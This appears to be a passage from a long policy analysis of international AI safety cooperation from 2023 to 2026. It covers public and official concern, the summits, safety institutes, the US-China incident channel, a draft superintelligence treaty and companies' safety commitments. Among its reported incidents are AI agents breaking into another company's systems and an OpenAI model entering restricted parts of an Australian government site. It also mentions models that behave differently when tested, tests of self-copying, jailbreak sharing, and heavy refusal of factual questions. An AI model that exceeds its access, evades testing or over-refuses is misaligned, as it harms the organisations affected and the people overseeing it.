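Governments held their first AI summit in 2023, when many officials were alarmed. They have held three more since, while official concern fell and then partly recovered. If cooperation depends on fear, it should have shrunk in 2025 and grown again in 2026. A government may sign a weaker declaration because it is less worried or because it has found something it wants more, so testing this prediction requires measuring fear separately from cooperation.

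### Who was worried, and when

Polls about AI are easy to misread because answers depend so much on wording. In September 2026, 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A few months earlier, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a poll in which only 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. The two results don't conflict, because people can worry about something they think unlikely. They also don't show that concern rose over the summer, since measuring a trend requires repeating the same question.

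Pew Research Center (2026) has the longest survey series. Since 2021 it has asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to 52 percent in summer 2023, and has changed little since.

Other pollsters repeated their questions while officials changed their tone. YouGov (2025) asked people whether AI would have a negative effect on society and whether they were concerned that it would end the human race. YouGov (2026) repeated the question about society.

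 MarketingProfs reported the figure on extinction for late 2024, from an earlier YouGov poll. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked about jobs.

| View among American adults | 2023–2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 52% (summer 2023), 51% (August 2024) | 50% (June) | 52% (June) |
| AI will have a negative effect on society | 34% (December 2024) | 40% (March), 47% (June) | 46% (April) |
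| Concerned that AI will end the human race | 36% (late 2024) | 37% (March), 43% (June) | |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | | 56% (April) | 70% (March) |

Public concern about AI did not fall in 2025. The share of Americans who expected AI to harm society rose by 13 percentage points in the six months around the Paris summit, where the US vice president dismissed worries about safety.

But few voters treat AI as a priority. In Jain's poll, only 6 percent named it as one of their top two issues. Among all voters, 25 percent thought extinction likely but did not list AI, and only about 2 percent thought extinction likely and listed it. Many voters thought the risk was high, but so few prioritized it that politicians could ignore the issue without losing many votes.

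The evidence on public concern about AI in late 2026 is mixed. News coverage, such as Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), described a new peak, but answers to Quinnipiac University Poll's question about whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives had changed little since March. Fear of extinction has also risen unevenly. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent now, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. A Republican administration therefore faces less pressure from its own supporters than the national averages suggest.

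There is no comparable poll of officials, so their concern has to be judged from what they publish and do. Kraus traces the G7's statements on AI from 2016 and finds early enthusiasm, then caution after ChatGPT, then enthusiasm again in 2025. NATO changed in a similar way. Its 2024 AI strategy had a section on misuse, but a year later the allies planned to adopt new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need and accepted some risk in doing so. On this longer view, the alarm officials expressed in 2023 and 2024 was unusual. Their tone changed again in 2026. Bessent, for example, first ranked China above other AI risks, then called for working with China on those risks.

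Experts' views are harder to track. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2022 and 2023, and both times the median respondent gave about a 5 percent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. These surveys came before the 2025 turn, so they can't show whether experts' estimates later fell. In a 2024 Pew survey, 47 percent of AI experts were more excited than concerned about AI in general, compared with 11 percent of the public.

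### Four summits

| Summit | Severe risk in the main declaration | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Named chemical and biological weapons and AI that evades human oversight | 27 countries and the EU; China took part but did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | No mention of catastrophe; a general call for safe and trustworthy AI | About 60 countries and organizations, including China; the United States and Britain refused |
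| New Delhi, February 2026 | No mention of catastrophe; support for secure AI and voluntary measures by industry | More than 80 countries and organizations, including the United States, Britain and China |

The Seoul entry refers to the ministers' statement, which went further than the leaders' shorter one. The ministers also promised to work on thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer took precautions. They hoped to have proposals by the next summit, in Paris. This plan was the closest the summits had come to a shared limit on AI, but governments dropped it within a year, and neither the Paris declaration nor the New Delhi one contained thresholds. Companies made separate promises at Seoul.

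The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance complained of "hand-wringing about safety" and warned that heavy regulation could paralyze the technology. The British government said the declaration did too little to address national security and lacked practical detail on global governance, so its refusal is poor evidence that it had become less worried. France, the host, had planned from the start to give more attention to economic opportunity, and the summit ended with announcements of investments worth more than 100 billion euros.

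A year later the United States signed the New Delhi declaration, but the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. It was easier to get the United States to sign because the declaration required so little of its signatories. From Bletchley to New Delhi, the number of signatories roughly tripled and the warnings about severe risk disappeared. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Walt warned that allies can keep meeting and issuing communiqués after their interests have diverged, which describes the summits fairly well.

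### What changed when the institutes changed their names

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. Kraus acknowledges that this could be seen as largely a rebranding, but notes one real change in the institute's focus. In 2023 it had pledged to study bias and misinformation. In 2025 it said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud.

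The institute also kept working on the loss of human control over AI, the danger that officials might most easily have dropped as speculative. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, with support from Canada's institute and several companies. It also continued to test whether models could copy themselves to other computers. The British institute's work thus narrowed after the renaming, but still covered most of the concerns that had led the government to create it.

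The American case is more ambiguous. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. CAISI still tests models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and has continued to test American companies' models with the British institute. But its new remit includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which would put it at odds with some of its partners.

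CAISI also evaluates foreign AI, and in September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable than leading American ones and easier for attackers to hijack. These findings may be useful for safety, but they also support the case for buying American models. Wallander's idea of general assets explains why the institute survived a change of government, since its testers and methods can be used to manage a common hazard or to compete with a rival. Having such assets doesn't guarantee that the institute will keep working on the common hazard.

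Both institutes are small. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that Britain's initial commitment of £100 million over two years was less than the major AI companies spend in a week. Their small budgets may have helped the institutes survive, because closing them would save little, but they also limit how many models the institutes can test in depth.

### The testing network

The international network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election. By then, several member institutes had tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1, in a joint trial and found that small differences in method could change the results. A second exercise covered models in ten languages, and tests of AI agents followed in 2025. The joint testing therefore continued, and moved on to harder problems, while official concern was falling.

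The network has no large common budget, and each government pays for its own institute. At the first meeting, governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research, mainly on AI-generated content. The American share, $3.8 million, was to come from USAID, which the Trump administration closed the next year as part of its general cuts to foreign aid. Joint work on AI can lose money this way even when no official has decided against it.

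The network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science", which describes what its members had mostly been doing. The change also made membership easier to defend in Washington. But the new name no longer commits members to a purpose. A government could measure how well AI agents handle office work, publish the results and be a member in good standing without studying any severe risks.

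### The scientific reports and the United Nations

Scientists also kept producing the International AI Safety Report, publishing an interim version before the Seoul summit, the first full edition just before Paris, and the second just before New Delhi. In late 2025, as governments were showing less interest, they added two shorter updates because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report. Thirty countries and three international organizations (the EU, the United Nations and the OECD) nominated the advisory panel for the 2025 edition, though they are sometimes wrongly described as 33 governments. The second edition's panel was similar in size but had no listed American nominee. The British government pays for much of the work, so losing its support could do more damage than the American absence did.

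Singapore started a parallel effort in April 2025, two months after the Paris summit, to bring scientists together to agree on what safety research the world most needs. It held a second meeting in May 2026. The resulting document, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes, but nobody from CAISI is listed.

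Because incidents of misuse had grown sharply, the Singapore group added a section on societal resilience, meaning preparation for harm that developers fail to prevent. They also said that models that behave differently when they detect a test are a major practical problem for testers. They argued that much safety research benefits every country with little or no loss of competitive advantage. The work may have lasted because Chinese and American researchers can agree on which problems need solving without either country giving up models or sales.

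The United Nations has created two AI bodies despite American opposition. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is planned to meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel covers only non-military AI, and its reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. When the assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favor, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that the UN can do much to restrain powerful states or companies, and they warn that seeking consensus there tends to produce the weakest text that everyone can accept. The UN's advantage is that it includes the countries outside the testing network, which are most of the world.

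Most of the shared science continued after official concern faded. Most of that work costs governments little, and several of them, including Britain and Singapore, wanted to continue it when Washington had lost interest. The proposed thresholds, which could have forced a company to delay a model, were dropped. It is harder to say whether the science has made AI safer, since no comparable group of countries went without it.

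### Why officials turned in 2025

Officials seem to have lost interest in some AI risks more than others, and to have lost the most interest in regulation. The simplest explanation is that they came to think AI was less dangerous. More than two years had passed since ChatGPT without a catastrophe, and people had found many uses for AI. But officials probably still believed in severe risks, because both the British and American institutes kept testing for them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which criticized red tape, also called for testing powerful models for national security risks.

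The change of US government explains much more. Kraus lists several projects, including talks with China, that the Biden administration had led and that lost priority under Trump. Some Republicans also saw "AI safety" as a cover for left-wing policy on race, gender and misinformation, which helps explain why American officials dropped the word "safety" but kept some of the work. Other governments had reason to go along, because the Trump administration had threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules it considered unfair to American companies.

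France had already reversed its position by late 2023, when it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose AI models such as the one behind ChatGPT. About 18 months earlier, it had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to cover them. In between, the French company Mistral had raised 105 million euros to build such models. One of its co-founders, the former digital minister Cédric O, warned that the costs of complying with the act could kill the company. Trump's election came a year too late to explain the reversal. Commercial hopes fit the timing better, though the sequence alone doesn't prove that Mistral changed the government's mind.

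Competition with China is harder to separate from the other causes. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a model that seemed to bring China close to the American companies, and a prominent Trump supporter called it "AI's Sputnik moment". The Paris summit opened three weeks later. But the United States was already restricting China's access to advanced chips in 2023, when both countries signed the Bletchley declaration, so rivalry alone doesn't rule out cooperation. It may have mattered more in 2025 because the gap had narrowed and the new administration was more inclined to see safety rules as a handicap.

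In the two-state model's terms, the 2025 turn away from cooperation looks more like a rise in the temptation to race than a fall in the perceived probability of catastrophe. Reminding officials of the danger may therefore do little to restore cooperation if they already believe the danger is real but care more about winning.

Official concern about AI risk rose in 2026, which politics and commerce alone do not explain. Trump was still president, the rivalry with China continued, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that revenue from the most advanced models had grown more than fivefold in a year. The rise in concern came amid a growing number of incidents, including one in July in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. Perceived risk does seem to influence governments, even when they have strong incentives to race. But its main international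 result so far has been the US-China incident channel, which places no limits on anyone's AI.

### Does progress need a crisis?

In March 2026, before most of these incidents, Wilkinson and colleagues argued that rapid progress on global rules for AI might become possible only after a crisis. The United States has little reason to accept international limits on an industry it leads. China can't accept inspections that would expose its models to outsiders. Smaller countries want access to the technology and don't want to offend the countries that supply it. A disaster might change these interests by making inaction worse for these countries than cooperation, but better-designed summits can't.

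They think only some disasters would lead to cooperation. The disaster should have a clear cause and fall under existing institutions, both of which helped after Chernobyl. It should also hurt all the major powers about equally, in a field where people already trust the experts. An AI failure that froze financial markets might qualify. A disaster that hurt only one country, or that each side could blame on the other, might make cooperation harder.

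One of their cases, the WannaCry attack of May 2017, shows that a warning shot can change a country's own rules while leaving international cooperation largely unchanged. WannaCry was a malicious program that locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day and demanded payment. It disrupted hospitals across Britain and cost the country's health service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organizations hadn't installed it. After the attack, Britain centralized its response to cyberattacks under a national body with recognized technical skill. Internationally, the attack helped governments clarify that hospitals should be off limits, but it produced few new arrangements because no institution had the authority or the plans to respond.

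One proposal is for governments to prepare the international response to a crisis in advance, by drafting treaty texts now, while they are under less pressure, and leaving the most divisive questions for later. Each text would have a fixed core, covering its purpose, main duties and method of enforcement, and separate modules that negotiators could add or leave out depending on the crisis. The 2016 agreement to cut HFCs under the ozone treaty is a precedent. American negotiators had a draft ready years before enough countries supported it, which sped up the final agreement.

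Having a treaty text ready would help with a problem in the two-state model, where states accept binding terms most readily while they are frightened. Fear may last only a few months, and negotiators who start without a draft could easily miss that period. With a draft, they could use it to reach an agreement that states would lose something by leaving. But the HFC draft could draw on a working treaty and producers who had substitutes to sell. An AI treaty would have neither, so even a good draft might go unused.

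Wilkinson and colleagues also want to give safety institutes formal duties in a crisis. The institutes now mostly do research and give advice. Under the proposal, governments would agree in advance on red lines, such as an AI system helping someone design a biological weapon. Crossing one would trigger emergency powers to demand data from a company or temporarily restrict a model's use, subject to court review. The institutes' network could host teams of experts from allied countries to diagnose what had gone wrong. Developers would build in ways to shut a system down.

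These duties would give an institute a purpose even in years without a crisis, but they might also provoke opposition. A government that tolerates a small research body may be less willing to accept one that can interrupt a profitable product. CAISI's remit to resist burdensome foreign rules suggests that Washington might oppose an international team with such powers.

Some AI safety researchers object to relying on warning shots. A disaster may come too late, or the first serious loss of control may leave no chance to recover. Even if a disaster came early, governments might draw the wrong lesson from it. If someone used AI to design a virus, investigators might never establish that AI had helped, just as they have never settled where COVID-19 came from. If AI-driven hackers shut down a power grid, governments might respond by buying more AI for defense. Incidents that gradually worsen may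 cause no shock, because people get used to each one before the next. By the time a system clearly misbehaves, hospitals and banks may depend on it too much to switch it off.

The companies that build the most advanced models are the most likely to notice an alarming failure, but they also have the most to lose from publicizing it. An institute that tests models independently, or a rule that requires companies to report incidents, would therefore help governments recognize such failures as well as respond to them.

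Wilkinson and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They call their approach "explicitly second-best" and say it would be better for governments to agree before a crisis. Preparing for a disaster doesn't require waiting for one, but a government could easily pay for drafts and exercises while putting off any limit on AI until events force it to act. Governments have the least excuse for delaying the plan's domestic emergency powers, because a country can give its own institute the right to demand data from AI companies without first persuading Washington or Beijing.

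## The US-China dialogue and incident channel

American and Chinese companies make nearly all of the most capable AI models, but their governments have held few official talks about AI's dangers. The talks began under President Biden, stopped after one round, and resumed under President Trump with different officials in charge.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Biden and Xi agreed to their governments' first talks on AI in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, and their officials met in Geneva the following May. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. They issued no joint statement and never held a second round. In November 2024, two months before Biden left office, he and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries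 had never said this together, though the United States gave up little by doing so because its policy already required human control.

The next agreement came in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing and the two leaders decided their governments should talk about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). These would be the first official AI talks of Trump's presidency. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Bessent would lead the American side.

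On September 20 Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan and proposed that each country tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent described this as a way to communicate and nothing like a treaty. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks, although China has long wanted to reopen that issue. Xi arrived in Washington that week, and by the end of his visit both governments had announced a dialogue and an incident channel.

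In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

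### What the two governments agreed

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' September statements, which are only a few sentences long and nearly the same.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
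| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House said he and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's statement kept the usual term. The difference is probably harmless, but it's a small reason not to rely on one government's account of what both agreed to.

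Several of the more ambitious points come only from the American side. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not mention testing before release or human authority over important decisions. The Shenzhen agreement on military AI also rests on Bessent's account. If both sides confirm it, the agreement would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" ones, and he didn't explain how either country would check the other's compliance. A commander who expects to lose a fast-moving battle may be tempted to take humans out of the decision, and the other country would not be able to see that this had happened.

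The incident channel is still mostly undefined. Neither government has said who would staff it, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side must do after an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

A June 2026 incident shows how much depends on the threshold for an alert. An OpenAI model entered, without permission, parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics that were closed to the public. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. Under Bessent's original proposal, this would probably not have counted as a national security event, and any alert would have gone to Beijing, not to Australia. Yet if the website had been Chinese, Beijing would surely have wanted to know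 quickly that nobody had ordered the intrusion. The channel also depends on companies telling US officials promptly, because the government can only pass on what it knows.

By early December 2026, neither government appeared to have published an account of the November exchange or a date for opening the channel.

### Cooperation and rivalry in the same month

In the ten days between Bessent's speech and his return from Shenzhen, the United States also took two large steps against China's AI industry. On November 16, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. The State Department announced an agreement with American partners to protect AI supply chains.

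This agreement is the San Francisco Declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led economic security group. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), relaying the *Financial Times*, counted nine governments and said the purpose was to guard technology exposed to risks from China. By the official announcement there were ten. Sputnik's *美国与其他九个国家签署保护人工智能技术的宣言* (2026), a Chinese-language report from Russian state media, lists them as the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They promised to protect materials, software, know-how, ports, power supplies and communications. The declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

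The leaders' public positions are just as mixed. Trump has called fears of AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" to help China win. The Straits Times reports that when he and Xi agreed on the alert system, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His government also rejects global governance of AI. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", and he has said that the technology must stay under human control. But Chinese state media had treated American warnings about AI as a scare tactic meant to keep the United States ahead.

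Each side has suspected that the other's alarm about AI is a trick. This is a particular problem for an incident channel, because an official who thinks the other government exaggerates the dangers for advantage may not believe its warnings.

### Which threat is organizing whose cooperation?

The United States cooperates with other countries on AI mainly to counter China, and AI is only a secondary reason for it to work with Beijing. Less than two weeks before he proposed the alert system, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). The two agreements reflect these priorities. The partners against China have five working groups, while the channel with China has no announced staff.

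America's partners have more varied reasons. Six of the ten signatories (Australia, Britain, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States) also belong to the AI testing network. If their fear of AI accidents faded, they would still have China as a reason to work together, but the work would probably shift from testing models toward guarding chips. Qatar and the Emirates are building large data centers and need American chips, so they may have signed mainly to keep their supply.

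China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese commentators claimed that Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the race. That explanation flatters China, but it may be partly true. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials argued that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses.

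This makes the channel less dependent on fear of AI than it looks. The two governments also want to learn about each other and avoid misreading each other, and they will want this for as long as they are rivals. Trump agreed to the channel while dismissing the danger that is supposed to justify it, so an arrangement this modest evidently doesn't need both leaders to be frightened. An agreement to restrain AI development would be different, because in the threshold model the less worried state decides whether restraint lasts.

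### Would the channel outlast the fear?

Keeping the channel open would take little effort, but using it could hurt the government that reports an incident. That government admits that one of its laboratories lost control of something, and may reveal what the laboratory's models can do. If officials became less worried about AI, they could leave the channel open but decide that fewer and fewer incidents were worth reporting.

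The channel's legal form gives it little protection if the sense of shared threat fades. The public record consists of separate statements by the two governments, with no treaty and no withdrawal clause. Even the original Moscow-Washington hotline had a signed memorandum with a technical annex. But because the arrangement is informal, a president could easily improve it by adding thresholds and duty officers without asking the Senate.

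Trade officials are an unusual choice for an AI dialogue. China's Commerce Ministry described the September exchange as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In Geneva, the American delegation came from the White House and the State Department, and China's came from its Foreign Ministry. Trade officials will keep meeting whether or not anyone is worried about AI, because they have to manage a tariff truce that now runs until January 10, 2027. Those meetings give the dialogue regular occasions to continue, but they also expose it to disputes over soybeans and rare earths. Trade officials are also unlikely to be able to judge whether a model has escaped control.

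The arrangement's greatest weakness is that it depends on Trump and Xi. In Shenzhen, Trump assured Xi that their countries would stay out of trouble "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent has likewise said that the relationship between the two presidents defines relations between their countries (Newsroom America, 2026, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*). Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the Geneva talks did not survive the last change of president, even though AI had become more capable in the meantime.

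Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, is more hopeful. He told the Associated Press that the September agreements, which include a planned memorandum on military crisis communication, suggest an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (quoted in Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). That may be the intention, but China cancelled several military contacts and suspended climate talks when House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022. It did so even though neither government had become less worried about the climate. The climate talks resumed after about three months, while the military contacts took more than a year to recover.

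If the sense of shared threat fades, the channel would probably remain in place but go unused. A crisis over Taiwan or chips is more likely to close it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two countries need a habit of talking before anything goes wrong. Regular test messages and a few practice alerts about minor incidents would help build that habit and show whether anyone answers.

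### What rivals can safely share

Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices raises the problem that Ding found in nuclear safety, where help with a complex system can expose secrets. Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, tried to sort AI safety research by how much danger of this kind it carries. They considered whether joint work might

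- advance dangerous capabilities worldwide;
- help a rival catch up;
- expose sensitive information;
- give a rival an opening to do harm, for example by planting a flaw in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues found two areas suitable for cooperation: verification and shared protocols. Verification lets a country show that it is keeping an agreement, for example by proving that a data center isn't training a forbidden model without revealing what it is training. Shared protocols include agreed procedures for running tests or handling an incident. The researchers were more cautious about shared infrastructure and joint evaluations of dangerous capabilities. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains some knowledge of how to make one, and the results show how advanced a country's AI laboratories are.

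By this reasoning, American and Chinese officials could safely compare how they organize testing before release, but not the most sensitive tests or their results. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting by sharing limited technical information that leaves out sensitive details, according to EconoTimes.

Protocols and verification methods, the two safe areas, would fare differently if fear faded. Any developer can use a good testing procedure, so protocols are general assets in Wallander's sense. Verification methods are valuable mainly if governments want an agreement to verify, and a government that had stopped worrying might stop funding them. They take years to develop, so if it became frightened again, it might not have them when it wanted them. The paper deals with technical risks, but politicians may also oppose harmless cooperation with a rival because it looks weak.

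### A draft treaty on superintelligence

MIRI's researchers have worked out what a far more demanding agreement would require. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, November 2025) includes a draft text for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would stop developing more powerful general AI until they could do so safely, but could keep using existing systems.

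The main limit is on computing power. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, well below what leading companies were already using, and requires monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. To enforce this, members would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into facilities that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars when new, so the rule would also apply to universities and small companies. The inspectors would also track chip production, and members would ban research that made powerful AI easier to build or the treaty harder to verify.

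The limits have to be adjustable because progress in algorithms would undermine fixed ones. Suppose developers learned each year to get the same capability from a third of the computing power. After five years, a cap of 10^24 operations would allow a model that would take about 2.4 × 10^26 operations today (3^5 × 10^24). The draft therefore has a technical body review the limits and recommend changes. This resembles the ozone treaty's adjustments, except that the ozone panels could point to falling CFC levels, while these experts would be asking members to give up more to prevent something that had never happened.

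The withdrawal terms are much stricter than those in the nuclear treaties. The agreement would have no end date. A member could leave with a year's notice, but during that year it would have to help inspectors certify that it would be unable to build dangerous AI afterward. A country that followed these terms would gain almost nothing by leaving, whereas the United States was free to build missile defenses once it left the ABM Treaty.

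If fear declined, those terms would restrain only members that chose to follow them. A member that no longer believed in the danger could expel the inspectors and keep the chips on its territory. The draft allows the others to respond with "protective actions", which could include sanctions, sabotage and, in the extreme, force. Between nuclear powers, that threat is believable only if the country making it fears superintelligence more than war. If both countries stopped worrying, nobody would enforce the treaty, and if only one did, the other's attempt to enforce it could cause a catastrophe.

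Rivalry might hold the agreement together for a while. A government that had lost its fear of AI could still value a treaty that kept its rival from reaching superintelligence first. Such a treaty would probably appeal more to the leading country than to the one behind, which would be accepting second place indefinitely. The treaty's large inspectorate might not save it, just as a large staff did not save the International Refugee Organization.

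Meanwhile, success would remove the reminders. With no new frontier models there would be fewer alarming incidents, and voters would see only the cost.

### The case against the treaty

The first objection is to the premise. Someone who thinks AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe will see the treaty as giving up new medicines and scientific discoveries for protection against a remote danger. If AI would have found cures, delaying it also harms the people who needed them. Supporters can reply that current systems would remain available and that extinction would be far worse, but this doesn't resolve the dispute between people who disagree about the odds.

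Others who take the danger seriously still distrust the proposed limits. A few people with a good idea could get around them, so governments would have to watch researchers as well as chips, and some governments would use that power against people they already wanted to watch. Inspectors might also miss a secret project, which a closed society could probably hide more easily than an open one. An honest member would then have stopped while its rival continued. Even some advocates of slowing down don't want to risk this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for cooperation with China on regulation but also wants to prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power.

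A treaty that lasted only a few years could leave the world worse off than no treaty. By the time it collapsed, companies would have faster chips and many untested ideas, and could make several years' progress in a rush, with rivals watching each other closely and safety teams out of practice. The draft tries to limit this by restricting research and monitoring chip production, but those terms are among the hardest to enforce. Its supporters would say that even a few years are worthwhile if researchers use them to learn how to control advanced AI systems. That depends on governments funding the research throughout the pause, even when the danger seems least urgent.

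Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. The incident channel is all that Washington and Beijing have managed so far, and it does not require either of them to give up any chips.

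## Cooperation among AI companies

Like governments, competing AI companies have begun to cooperate on safety. In March 2025 the six members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to warn one another, and most leading developers have publicly promised to hold back models they can't make safe. The companies have kept exchanging warnings, but some weakened their promises in 2025 and early 2026. An accident in July 2026 alarmed them again.

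### What rivals tell one another

The Frontier Model Forum's members and their lawyers spent about a year deciding what to share, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The members have since exchanged safety procedures and collections of jailbreaks, which are ways to make a model ignore its safeguards, according to the forum's *Progress Update*. They haven't published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell how much they share or whether a member has ever reported something embarrassing. A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, so a company loses little by sharing it, but has more to lose by reporting that its own model can do something alarming.

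The members also use the forum for a purpose that has little to do with accidents. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using it to detect Chinese attempts to copy their models by training on the models' answers, according to the article *Frontier Model Forum*, which credits Bloomberg. The forum's channels are general assets in Wallander's sense, so they would probably survive a loss of interest in AI accidents, but the companies might then use them mainly against Chinese competitors.

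In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more and made more mistakes. Each company let the other publish criticism of its models. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to its Claude models for breaking its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests. The companies described the exercise as a pilot and had no obligation to repeat it.

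### Promises that depend on rivals

Open Philanthropy notes that 16 companies signed a set of safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each promised to publish a framework before the Paris summit defining what level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. These frameworks connect test results to decisions. For example, according to the Frontier Model Forum, a company might ask novices to carry out a simulated step in a biological attack with and without a model's help. If the model helps them too much, the company has to add safeguards. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can accept a promise like this because it doesn't restrict a company until a model reaches the threshold.

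By the end of 2025, the nonprofit evaluator METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks, including all six members of the forum. Several signatories had published nothing. Google had a framework, but in March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing a safety report on it, describing the release as experimental.

Other companies revised their safety commitments so that they can depend on what rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, which sets out safeguards for its most capable models. OpenAI may now relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the overall danger had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the change would not add much risk. Google also said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protections might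 depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Anthropic made the largest change. Its 2023 policy committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and said instead that it would delay development if it both led the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it made little sense to promise to stop alone while competitors raced ahead.

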